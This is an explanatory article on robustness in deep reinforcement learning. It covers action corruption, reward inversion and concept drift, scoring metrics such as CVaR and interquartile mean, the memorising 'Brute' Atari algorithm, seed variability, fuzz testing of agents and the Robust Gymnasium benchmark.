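# Robustness to action corruption, reward inversion and concept drift in deep reinforcement learning

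## What are action corruption, reward inversion and concept drift?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total score. It is used in video games, robot control and the training of language models. Action corruption, reward inversion and concept drift are three problems such a program can face. In action corruption, the environment carries out a different action from the one the program chose. In reward inversion, the program receives the score with its sign reversed, so good results count as bad ones. In concept drift, the rules of the environment change over time. Researchers impose these disturbances deliberately because a program that scores well in the simulator where it trained can fail badly elsewhere. The effect depends heavily on whether the program is still learning when the disturbance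 begins.

### The loop

The learning program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen or the joint angles of a robot, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number, and the cycle repeats. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, reduces any problem of this sort to actions, states and rewards passing between agent and environment.

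The usual mathematical description of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $r(s, a)$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. The textbook treats this as a requirement on how the state is defined. If the speed of a ball matters, the state has to include it, so a single still image is not enough. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that authors often assume for simplicity that the observation reveals the whole state. Real systems frequently violate that assumption, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists memory and recurrent networks among the things an agent may then need.

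A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action, given an observation. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one play of a game, and its return is the sum of its rewards. For tasks with no natural end, this sum could grow without limit, so the textbook's definition discounts each reward, multiplying it by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every further step of delay. Learning means looking for a policy with a high expected return.

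In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes either the policy or estimates of future return from which the policy follows. The learning algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the network's parameters. Once training stops and the parameters no longer change, the policy is frozen. A frozen policy still responds to what the agent observes, but its response to any given observation no longer changes.

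### Where each disturbance enters

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, add "disruptors" to the MDP, written $D$. One step of the disturbed loop then runs as follows:

1. The environment is in state $s$ and has just produced the reward $r$.
2. The agent receives an observation $\tilde{s} = D_s(s)$ and a reported reward $\tilde{r} = D_r(r)$, either of which may differ from the original.
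3. The policy picks an action $a$ on the basis of $\tilde{s}$.
4. The environment executes $\tilde{a} = D_a(a)$.
5. The environment moves to its next state and produces its next reward, following rules that may differ from the nominal ones, meaning those of the undisturbed environment.

Action corruption is the effect of $D_a$. Gu and colleagues add random noise to a robot's motor commands. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025), a set of modified Atari games in which the agent chooses from a short list of buttons, replaces the chosen action by a random one with probability 0.3. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes a milder and older form, the "sticky action", in which the game ignores the agent's input with a fixed probability and repeats the last action it executed.

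One can fold this kind of corruption into the dynamics. Let $C(\tilde{a} \mid a)$ be the probability that the environment executes $\tilde{a}$ when the agent chose $a$. Barsainyan and colleagues then write the dynamics that the agent faces as

$$P_{AD}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{\tilde{a}} C(\tilde{a} \mid a)\, P(s' \mid s, \tilde{a}).$$

The probability of reaching $s'$ is an average over the actions the environment might execute, weighted by how likely each one is. If the environment replaces the chosen action with a uniformly random one with probability 0.3, a game with four actions still executes the chosen action 77.5% of the time, because the random draw sometimes picks it. With eighteen actions, this falls to about 71.7%, so the same setting of 0.3 is a slightly stronger disturbance.

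The formula has a consequence that is easy to miss. As long as $C$ stays constant, the result is an ordinary MDP with different dynamics. This fits the textbook's convention that a robot's motors and linkages belong to the environment, since the agent cannot change them at will. An agent that trains with an unreliable motor is solving a different problem from one that trains with a good motor, and the best attainable return may well be lower. (Sticky actions need one repair before the formula applies: the state has to include the previously executed action.)

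Reward inversion is the case $D_r(r) = -r$. The sign may be wrong on every step or only with some probability, called the flip rate. States and executed actions are unchanged. The definition requires a distinction between the reported reward, which the agent learns from, and the true reward, which an evaluator uses to judge the agent. Gu and colleagues make this distinction in their objective, which sums the environment's own rewards, not the reported ones.

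Suppose instead that the task itself had changed, so that what used to be good is now bad. The agent would receive the same rewards, but it would now be right to follow them. The two situations can't be told apart from the rewards alone, because they differ only in what the evaluator chooses to count as success.

A change in the task itself is a form of concept drift. Here the rules depend on time: $P$ becomes $P_t$ and the reward function becomes $r_t(s, a)$. Barsainyan and colleagues measure drift in the dynamics between two moments as

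$$\text{Drift}(t, t + \Delta t) = \mathcal{D}\big(P_t(\cdot \mid s, a)\,\|\,P_{t+\Delta t}(\cdot \mid s, a)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. They do not fix which divergence to use. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the old and the new probability of each outcome, weighted by the old probabilities. Take a robot whose "forward" command works 90% of the time and slips 10% of the time, and suppose that the floor gets wet and the figures become 60% and 40%. The divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.23$.

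This measure has gaps. It applies to one state and one action at a time, so a large drift may not matter if it occurs in a part of the environment that the agent never visits. It also leaves out the reward function, which needs a separate comparison. In a simulator with no randomness, each action leads to exactly one next state, so the Kullback–Leibler version becomes infinite if a change in gravity moves that state even slightly. Experimenters therefore tend to state the change in physical units. In one of their settings, Gu and colleagues make gravity swing between 9.81 (the Earth's value) and 19.62 (twice that) during training.

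Drift can also be sudden, gradual or recurring. In recurring drift, old rules return, and the agent may or may not have retained them.

### Is the agent still learning?

Each disturbance can enter an experiment in three ways, and a result from one tells little about the others.

When the same disturbance is present in both training and testing, a setup Gu and colleagues call "in-training", the agent can learn a policy that suits it. For instance, it can learn to keep further from a ledge when its steps are unreliable. A low return may mean that the agent learned badly or that no policy does well under such conditions.

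Some experiments introduce the disturbance only after training. The agent learns in nominal conditions, then the experimenter freezes its policy and tests it under the disturbance. Gu and colleagues call this "post-training". The test measures how well a policy learned in one environment works in another when the agent cannot adapt it.

**Disturbance during continued learning.** The conditions change while the algorithm goes on updating the network. The relevant measures are how far the return falls and how fast it recovers, if it does. *ARCLE* (2024), which turns a collection of coloured-grid puzzles into a reinforcement-learning environment, tested this by raising the number of colours from 2 to 10 in five phases. Every agent lost performance at each change, and one of the three network designs dropped to a success rate of 0% after the second change and did not adapt.

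An experiment's label is not a reliable guide to which of these it used. Gu and colleagues report a "post-training attack on reward" for a simulated running robot, but by their own description, they trained the agents with noise on the reward and then tested them with no attack. This matches neither of their two settings. The experiment is a legitimate way to measure how a faulty reward in training affects the finished policy, but it doesn't test what happens when the reward goes wrong after training. For an ordinary frozen policy, such a test would have almost nothing to measure, as a small example shows.

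### CartPole

CartPole is a standard beginner's task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. According to Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the documentation of the most common version, the agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves too far from the centre, or after 500 steps. Every step earns a reward of +1, including the one on which the pole falls, so the return is the number of steps in the episode, up to 500.

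Inverting the reward while an agent is learning gives it a reward of −1 for every step. An agent that balances the pole for the full episode receives a total of −500, while one that drops it after ten steps receives −10. The best policy under the reported reward is to end the episode as soon as possible, by tipping the pole or driving the cart out of bounds. A learning algorithm that works properly will learn this policy, and the true return will fall towards its minimum.

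The same inversion does not change how a frozen policy moves the cart. A policy that already balances the pole for 500 steps takes only the four numbers as input, not the reward. *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.policies*, from the widely used reinforcement-learning library Stable-Baselines3, shows the same arrangement in general, since the function that returns an action takes an observation and has no argument for the reward. Given the same starting position and random draws, the policy makes the same pushes whether the environment reports +1 or −1. It still balances the pole for 500 steps, but the logged total reward is −500 instead of 500.

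*ARCUS-H* (2026), a preprint on stress tests for trained policies, includes reward inversion as one of its four stresses, under the name "valence inversion". In a forum discussion of the preprint, a reviewer objected that inversion affects only the logged reward when the policy is frozen, and the developer agreed.

Action corruption and concept drift do affect a frozen policy, because they change its next observation. If the environment pushes left when the policy chose right, the pole ends up at a different angle, and the policy reacts to that angle. Heavier gravity also changes what the policy observes next. An inverted reward doesn't affect a frozen policy unless the designer feeds the previous reward into the network along with the observation. In that case, the policy may act differently when the sign flips.

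"The agent does the opposite of the task" is only a rough description of reward inversion, because the effect also depends on how the designer wrote the reward. The Farama Foundation's version has an option that gives 0 on ordinary steps and −1 on the step where the agent fails. Inverting this gives +1 for failing. An earlier fall is then worth more if rewards are discounted, but without discounting, a fall at step 10 is worth the same as one at step 400. The textbook mentions a maze with a reward of −1 for every step before the exit. Inverting that reward gives +1 for each step inside, so the best policy is never to leave.

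### Three meanings of "concept drift"

Barsainyan and colleagues take the term "concept drift" from the wider machine-learning literature, where it refers to target concepts that change as a hidden context shifts. Their formula, a divergence between $P_t$ and $P_{t+\Delta t}$, describes a change in dynamics.

Their experiments hide information from the agent instead of changing how the game works. In their version of Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, the episode starts normally, and after 300 steps the ball becomes invisible except within a certain window. The ball still moves as it did before. In the other three games, the switch also hides part of the picture. If $s$ is the true state of the game, the drift by their own formula is zero in all four. One can defend calling this concept drift, because the agent never has the true state and the sequence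 of images it sees does start to follow different rules. But their taxonomy has a separate category for hidden information, and coping with a vanishing ball doesn't show that an agent could cope with a ball that bounces differently.

In *ARCUS-H* the term has a third meaning, an offset added to the observation, $s_t + \delta_t$. A CartPole policy under this disturbance might receive a reading of three degrees for an upright pole and push to correct a lean that does not exist. The physics and the right response to each true position of the pole have not changed, so subtracting the offset would fully restore the old performance. Subtracting an offset would not correct for doubled gravity, because the pole would then respond differently to the same pushes.

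From here on, "concept drift" means a change over time in the environment's dynamics or reward function. An observation shift is a disturbance to what the agent sees in an environment that otherwise stays the same. The offset in *ARCUS-H* is clearly an observation shift, and the disappearing ball in Breakout is much closer to one than to concept drift.

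## What does average return leave out?

Suppose agent A earns a return of 500 in every test episode, while agent B earns 550 in 90% of episodes and 50 in the other 10%. Both average 500, so they look equally good in a table of average returns. Treating them as equally good may be fair for a video game, but it clearly isn't if B is a robot that falls over in its bad episodes.

### Other ways to score an agent

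One remedy is to average only the bad episodes. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q(u)\,du,$$

where $q(u)$ is the return that separates the worst fraction $u$ of episodes from the rest. With $\alpha = 0.1$, A scores 500 and B scores 50. The choice of $\alpha$ matters a good deal. With $\alpha = 0.2$, half of B's "worst" episodes are ordinary good ones and its CVaR rises to 300. With $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the plain average again. It also takes many episodes to estimate, since someone who runs B 20 times has a 12% chance of seeing no bad episode at all.

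CVaR over episodes describes one policy, but a learning algorithm produces a different policy each time someone runs it. Training involves random choices, such as the network's initial parameters and the actions the agent tries out. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and researchers usually train several agents with different seeds. The standard deviation of the agents' average returns measures how much performance varies between runs, but doesn't show whether an outlier did unusually well or failed. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes metrics for risk as well as variability, some for use during training and some for a fixed policy.

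The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarter of the runs and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends it because a few extreme runs can distort an ordinary mean, and the median can need far more runs to detect the same improvement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests game-playing agents on modified games, uses it as a headline figure because outliers can inflate the mean.

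But the interquartile mean can also discard failed runs as outliers. If an algorithm scores 500 in six of eight runs and 0 in the other two, its mean is 375 but its interquartile mean is 500, the same as if it had never failed. The 2021 paper's optimality gap suits this case better because it measures how far runs fall short of a target score, and scores above the target don't offset the failures.

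None of these measures requires a disturbance. The obvious measure for a stress test is the share of return retained, which is the return under the disturbance divided by the nominal return. An agent that drops from 500 to 400 retains 80%. A useless agent that earns 10 with or without the disturbance retains 100%, so the share means little without the nominal return. The share is also misleading when returns are negative. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step, an agent that slows from 100 steps to 200 has a share of 200%, even though it did worse. Inverting the reward gives the frozen CartPole policy a share of −100%, although its behaviour is unchanged.

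If the agent is still learning, one can also measure recovery time, the number of steps or episodes until the return climbs back to a chosen level, such as 90% of its old value. Recovery time doesn't measure how far the return fell. It also has no finite value for an agent that never recovers, like the network in the coloured-grid puzzles that stayed at 0%. The changed environment may also be too hard for any agent to reach the old level.

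### The Brute

A test can reveal unreliable behaviour only if something in it varies. Almost nothing varied in the early version of the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari games for research. The original console had no source of randomness, so each game began in the same state and the same sequence of button presses always led to the same score.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* describes an algorithm, the Brute, that exploits this. The Brute keeps a tree of every history it has encountered, where a history is the complete record of actions and screens since the start of the game. For each history, it stores the rewards it received and what came next. It works backwards from the ends of the tree to find the highest-scoring branch, then replays that branch, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one.

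The Brute uses the screens only as labels in this tree. It cannot recognise that two screens are similar, so a slightly different screen starts a new history. In a deterministic game, the labels add no information because the actions already determine what appears on the screen, so the Brute is searching for a good fixed list of button presses.

The experiment compared it with two methods that do use what is on the screen. One was the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future return of each action from recent images. The other was a simpler linear method with hand-designed visual features. Each algorithm played five games for 50 million frames and was scored on the average of its last 100 episodes. The experimenters then repeated everything using sticky actions with a repeat probability of 25%.

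| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scored about twice as high as DQN in the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. With sticky actions, its Asterix score fell by 96%, while DQN's fell by 11%.

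The Brute's performance collapses because it relies on memorised action sequences. A change of button takes effect on the intended frame with probability 0.75, so a plan with 20 changes runs exactly as intended about 0.3% of the time. After the first slip, the Brute is probably in a history it has never encountered, so it has no stored continuation. DQN can still pick a sensible action because the screen it receives looks much like thousands of others in its training data.

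Scores from a deterministic game cannot distinguish a policy that dodges an obstacle because it detects it on the screen from a fixed list of button presses that happens to contain the same moves. Both produce the same frames and the same score every time. Measuring the tail with CVaR doesn't help either, because CVaR equals the mean when all episodes are identical. To tell the two apart, the tester has to change something that only the reacting policy can cope with.

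One common protocol lets the game idle for a random number of frames before the agent takes over, but this is too weak to prevent memorisation from working. The game is then as deterministic as before, so methods like the Brute only need to memorise a few more openings and still do well. Randomly replacing actions can be too harsh, because in a game such as Q\*bert a single wrong move throws the player off a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can let go of the button before it reaches the edge and will usually stop in time.

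The researchers trained every agent from scratch under sticky actions, so the figures compare two training runs. They don't show how much a DQN policy trained on the deterministic games and then frozen would have lost. Sticky actions were also somewhat more harmful to reacting agents than their designers intended. The linear method lost 18% of its score in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* also reproduces an older result by Hausknecht and Stone, who used evolved neural networks on 61 games. Networks that had memorised the deterministic games did much worse under mild randomness. Networks trained with random perturbations scored lower in the deterministic games but were more robust under other conditions, so choosing by deterministic score would have favoured the more fragile networks.

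### Same algorithm, different agents

Training in a deterministic simulator is repeatable only if the seed is the same. *GzDRL* (2026) shows this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on a hovering task, with the simulator, settings and hardware held fixed. The learning curves from five runs with the same seed coincided, while those from five runs with different seeds spread widely.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found that results varied widely across random seeds in simulated robot tasks and concluded that fair comparisons need many runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes one of its experiments, in which the researchers ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings but different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two curves could look as if they came from different algorithms. All the deep reinforcement learning papers that the 2017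 study reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, so some of the improvements they reported may have been luck. *Let's Play Again* (2019) adds that a researcher who tries several seeds and reports the good ones is selecting for chance.

More seeds and better statistics make the average return more accurate, but they don't show whether the agents behave the same way. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make a simulated cheetah run. In three ordinary training runs, one agent started with a small hop, another began by walking, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump. If an engineer changes the reward and the next agent moves differently, they can't easily tell whether the new reward or the new seed caused the difference.

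Their method for making runs more alike starts with an agent that learns a value $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the future return after action $a$ in state $s$, and picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/T)$. A lower temperature $T$ makes the agent prefer the highest-valued action more strongly. Suppose one run values two actions at 10 and 9, and another run values them at 9 and 10. At $T = 0.1$, the first run picks the first action more than 99.9% of the time and the second run almost never does. At $T = 5$, the two runs pick it about 55% and 45% of the time, so their small disagreement about values no longer produces opposite behaviour.

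Hussing and colleagues prove a general version of this. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the two runs' values in a state, and both runs use a temperature of at least $\Delta/\kappa$, then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their choices in that state is at most $2\kappa$. The example also shows the drawback of a high temperature, since at $T = 5$ each agent takes the action with the lower learned value almost half the time. The temperature should therefore fall as the runs' values get closer. A single run has no access to other runs' values, so the method trains two value networks within each run and uses the disagreement between them in place of $\Delta$.

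On 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each, this reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold, without lowering returns when the setting was well chosen. Minimizing the divergence lowered returns by about 5% with one base algorithm and more than 10% with the other. The effect on the spread of returns is less general than the paper's abstract suggests. The spread shrank by up to 50% with MAD-SAC, which supplements the agent's experience with data from a learned model, but not with the simpler soft actor-critic (SAC), where individual runs sometimes failed to learn at all.

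The interquartile mean can hide failed runs. For a comparison with fixed high temperatures, which make some runs fail, Hussing and colleagues switched to the ordinary mean because it is more sensitive to those runs.

Consistent agents are easier to debug, but they aren't necessarily robust. If ten agents have all learned the same wide jump, they share any weaknesses that jump has. These experiments used undisturbed tasks, so they didn't test robustness to disturbance.

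### Close to a good policy

Performance can also swing widely within a single run. In the Atari game Centipede, the linear method from the Brute experiment reached a high score early and then lost it, while DQN peaked lower but was steadier. Many researchers at the time reported the score of the best policy found during training, which leaves out such collapses. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends reporting the average score over the last episodes of training instead.

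In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied how a single update affects a policy's return. They collected 600 policies for a simulated walking robot from training runs of PPO, SAC and TD3. For each policy, they computed 1,000 alternative versions of the next update, each from a different batch of data, and ran every updated policy for 1,000 steps. The policies and the simulator were deterministic and each run started from the same state, so any difference in return came from the update.

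Policies with similar average returns after an update differed greatly in how widely those returns were spread. To measure the bad cases, Rahn and colleagues used the probability that the return $Y$ after one update falls below half of its most common value:

$$\text{LTP} = P\big[\,0 \le Y < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mode}(Y)\,\big].$$

For many policies, an ordinary training step had a chance well above zero of cutting the return by more than half. This left-tail probability reached roughly 10%.

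Rahn and colleagues paired successful and failing runs from the same starting policy, compared their cumulative rewards over time, and found that the failures were sudden. The two runs usually earned rewards at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep. A simulated walker then fell, which ended the episode. A simulated cheetah, whose episodes don't end early, got stuck in a position where it earned little, though it sometimes recovered. In a one-legged hopping task, two policies had similar returns but different gaits. The policy with a fragile neighbourhood had a curved gait and was sometimes faster, while the one with a stable neighbourhood stayed upright and could be slower.

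*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) finds a similar pattern in agents that learn by imitating recorded behaviour, without any reward. Good and bad policies lie very close together along the directions in which training moves the parameters. The imitation error changes smoothly over the same region, so someone who watches only the training error gets little warning that the policy has become worse. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) cites a finding by Sullivan and colleagues that returns drop off "cliffs" along the direction of PPO-style updates but apparently not along random directions. A tester who perturbs parameters at random may therefore miss these cliffs.

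*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) provides some contrary evidence. It found that the return looks like a very noisy function of the parameters when estimated from few samples, but a well-behaved one when estimated from many. Sampling noise can't explain the results of Rahn and colleagues, because they had removed it. The two findings are probably compatible. If episodes from different starting states fail at slightly different parameter values, the average return can change gradually even though each episode either succeeds or collapses.

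The training method also matters. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how large a change to a policy's parameters makes half of 64 perturbed copies fail the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which learn by testing perturbed copies, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the threshold for success. The comparison covers only policies that had solved their task, which excludes 27% of the PPO policies from the last five tasks.

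An agent that is still learning is directly at risk because its next update may be a bad one. A frozen policy doesn't face this risk, but Rahn and colleagues suggest that a stable neighbourhood may also help a policy withstand disturbances after deployment. This is plausible because a small change in parameters and a small disturbance to a motor both slightly alter the agent's movements. However, changing the parameters differs from changing the environment, so confirming the link would require a stress test of the same policies.

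### Searching for failures

A frozen policy can still fail from particular starting positions, and if these are rare, they barely lower the average. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a CartPole agent with PPO and tested it from 100,000 random starting states. It failed 226 times. Since every success earns 500, the average return was at least 498.8 out of 500. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is not much more informative, because the worst tenth of these tests contains all 226 failures and 9,774 perfect scores, and so still averages at least 488. To show the failures clearly, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.002.

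Fuzz testing, a technique from software engineering, looks for failures directly by running a program on many generated inputs until something breaks. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the input is usually a starting state or a layout of the environment. Many fuzzers use the return as a guide, slightly altering starting states with low returns because a failure may lie nearby.

In CartPole, the return does not help guide a search for failures, because a start from which the agent barely keeps the pole up earns 500, the same as one from which it balances easily. Two fuzzers that rely partly on returns, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, needed an average of 2,341 and 2,183 tests respectively to find the first failure, while random testing needed 492. Lin and colleagues' method, which ignores the return, needed 63. It spreads its tests evenly over the possible starts but begins with those a person would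 expect to be hard, such as a cart far from the centre and already moving fast.

The reward is more useful in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and loses one point per step. Slow successes therefore score lower than quick ones, and the failures were surrounded by slow successes. MDPFuzz found its first failure there after 96 tests, compared with 444 for the method of Lin and colleagues and 2,177 for random testing. In Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, some safe landings earned low returns and misdirected the search.

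The number of failures a search of this kind finds is not a failure rate. Even the 226 failures in 100,000 random tests depend on the range of starting states, which Lin and colleagues had changed from the standard task. To check that the agent was responsible for the failures, they confirmed that other agents could succeed from the same starting states.

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) gave five fuzzers and random testing 12 hours each on three tasks and counted distinct crashes. MDPFuzz found the most on all three. It only slightly outperformed random testing on Mountain Car, with 5,861 crashes against 5,731, but led by 11,945 to 8,026 on a two-legged walking robot. This doesn't contradict the CartPole result, because Kang and colleagues used an updated version of MDPFuzz, left CartPole out and measured the total number of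 crashes instead of the time to the first. They also counted crashes as distinct if the starting state or the path differed at all, and most of those that MDPFuzz found in a driving simulator were very similar. Random testing beat most of the specialised methods on the two simpler tasks, largely because it spends no time on computation.

The methods found failures from almost entirely different starting states, so an agent may still have other weaknesses after one fuzzer stops finding new failures.

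When each test is slow, it helps to predict which ones are worth running. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, trained a world model, a network that predicts what happens next in an environment, on the log of an agent's training. The model simulates an episode from each candidate starting point and estimates whether it ends in failure. The real simulator then runs only the candidates that seem most likely to fail. On three tasks, *DREAMTEST* found 22% to 79% more new failures than the best earlier method with the same number of simulator runs.

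Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in how earlier studies had scored such predictions. Those studies relied on the training log, which records whether each start led to failure at the time, but the agent kept learning afterwards. When Xu and colleagues re-ran the starts from a parking task with the final, frozen policy, the failure rate dropped from 2.6% to 1.4%. The agent succeeded on 71 starts where it had previously failed, and failed on 20 where it had previously succeeded.

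## What happens when an agent's actions are not carried out as chosen?

A worn motor or a slow radio link can alter every action an agent takes from then on, whereas a difficult starting state tests the agent only at the beginning of an episode. How much this hurts performance depends on the kind of fault, how much precision the task requires, and how soon the agent can observe and correct an error.

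### Kinds of corruption

Let $a_t$ be the action the agent chooses at step $t$ and $\tilde{a}_t$ the one the environment executes. We distinguish five kinds of corruption.

| Kind | Executed action $\tilde{a}_t$ | Possible physical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | a random action with probability $p$, otherwise $a_t$ | interference that garbles a command |
| Added noise | $a_t + \epsilon_t$, with $\epsilon_t$ random | vibration or an uneven motor response |
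| Weakened action | $k\,a_t$, with $k$ between 0 and 1 | a low battery or a worn motor |
| Permuted action | $\pi(a_t)$, with $\pi$ a fixed rearrangement of the actions | crossed wires |
| Delay | $a_{t-d}$, the action chosen $d$ steps earlier | slow processing or a slow network |

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of robot policies, adds a constant offset to the action, $a_t + b$, which imitates joints that have lost their calibration.

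Which fault does the most damage depends on whether the agent is still learning. Swapping left and right in CartPole makes a frozen policy push the cart the wrong way whenever the pole leans, so the pole soon falls. An agent that is still learning can get back to 500 steps, because only the action labels have changed. When random actions occasionally replace the chosen ones, a frozen policy may lose very little if it has time to correct the wrong pushes, but further learning cannot remove the randomness.

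A weakened action lies somewhere between the two. If a motor delivers half the force, an agent can learn to command twice as much, up to the motor's limit. A frozen policy may also partly make up for the loss, because it keeps pushing as long as the pole leans.

The corruption probabilities $C(\tilde{a} \mid a)$ can't model delay because they depend only on the current action, while a delayed environment executes an earlier one. To restore the Markov property, the state has to include the queue of commands not yet executed. With four actions and a delay of five steps, each original state has $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible queues. A policy that doesn't observe the queue is liable to overcorrect. It keeps issuing commands to fix an error that earlier commands are about to fix, and the robot begins to swing back and forth.

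*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) describes the Real-World RL Suite, an earlier benchmark that includes action delay as a test condition. Its benchmark tasks combine delayed actions with delayed observations and rewards, repeated actions, noise, failing sensors and altered physical parameters. Both learning algorithms performed drastically worse even at the mildest combined setting. Because that setting included all of these problems, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from delay.

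### Ten correct steps in a row

Suppose that an agent must make ten correct moves in a row, with four actions to choose from, and that the environment replaces its choice by a uniformly random action with probability 0.3. As in the earlier example with four actions, each step then goes wrong with probability 0.225. The chance that all ten go right is

$$0.775^{10} \approx 0.08.$$

An agent with a perfect policy therefore fails about 92% of the time. The Brute's memorised sequences in Atari games failed for a similar reason.

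Most tasks are more forgiving than this. If a mistake only wastes a step, the agent's chance of completing its ten moves rises to about 47% when it has 12 steps and about 90% when it has 15. If each mistake also undoes an earlier move, the agent needs about 18 steps on average, compared with 13 when mistakes only waste time. If mistakes are fatal at only two of the ten moves, for example where the path runs along a ledge, the agent succeeds 60% of the time.

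It also helps when several actions have the same effect. If two of the four actions would move the agent forward at each step, a random draw does harm only half the time. The chance of ten good steps without any recovery is then $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%. With three such actions, the chance rises to 46%.

These figures are based on the assumption that each replacement is independent of the one before, which poorly describes a jammed motor. If a motor failed completely in 22.5% of episodes and worked perfectly in the rest, the overall share of errors would be the same, but 77.5% of episodes would contain none. The replacement probability is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless one also knows how the errors cluster and what the task allows the agent to repair.

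### Robust Gymnasium

Gu and colleagues built Robust Gymnasium to let researchers test many disturbances with the same tools. Its tasks come from eleven sets. The simplest are two-dimensional games such as car racing. Others involve simulated walking robots, mazes, a robot arm in a kitchen, a hand with 24 joints, and a humanoid. One set adds safety limits, such as a maximum speed, and another divides a single robot's joints among several agents.

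The user picks a task, one or more disruptors, and a mode for each disruptor. Random noise and adversarial disturbance, in which an opponent picks the disturbance to do harm, can affect observations, rewards, actions or the environment. Two other modes apply only to the environment. An internal shift changes the robot, for instance by lengthening its torso, and an external disturbance changes its surroundings, such as by adding wind or a second robot arm that gets in the way. Disturbances can occur at every step, once per episode, at fixed intervals or at random times, and in training, testing or both. Some tasks support only some of these combinations.

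The main action experiment uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose motor commands range from −1 to 1. Gu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the commands of agents trained with PPO. Returns fell as the noise increased when it was present in both training and testing, and fell more sharply when it was present only in testing. Agents trained with SAC also did worse under disturbance.

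Their other action experiments apply the noise during training. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, they compared CRPO and PCRPO, two algorithms that aim for a high return while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. With noise of 0.15 or 0.3 on the actions, CRPO's performance degraded quickly. PCRPO was more robust and even got a higher return with the noise than without it. Gu and colleagues suggest that a suitable disturbance in training may improve performance. That is possible, but they used only three seeds for single-agent tasks, so the improvement could also be due to chance.

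MAPPO and IPPO extend PPO to several agents. In a version of HalfCheetah that two agents control jointly, both methods lost performance when noise affected both agents' actions. MAPPO lost less when the noise affected only one agent. These runs used five seeds because results vary more with several agents.

Finally, Gu and colleagues added noise to the actions of Ant, a four-legged robot, at only one step in 50. PPO's returns fell as the noise rose from 0.01 to 0.05 and then 0.1. The decline is surprisingly large for such small, rare disturbances, and differences between seeds may account for some of it. In a second comparison, disturbing the robot every 50 steps did more harm than every 100, but that noise affected observations, so the result isn't direct evidence about actions.

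The paper plots its returns as curves and gives no tables, so the direction of an effect is clearer than its size. The noise levels are also somewhat unclear, because the paper describes the second parameter of the Gaussian as the variance in its general description but as the standard deviation in the HalfCheetah experiment. If 0.1 were the variance, the standard deviation would be about 0.32 rather than 0.1.

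Gu and colleagues tested algorithms designed for robustness, but only against changes to the environment. One of them, OMPO, did worse when gravity and wind varied than in a steady environment. Another, RSC, performed more consistently than two other methods when the position of a door or an object changed between episodes. In the adversarial experiment, which targeted observations, a language model received the state and reward of the Ant task and returned a falsified state. This reduced PPO's performance more than uniform noise did. None of these results shows how well a robust algorithm copes with corrupted actions.

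### Balancing a pole under a steady push

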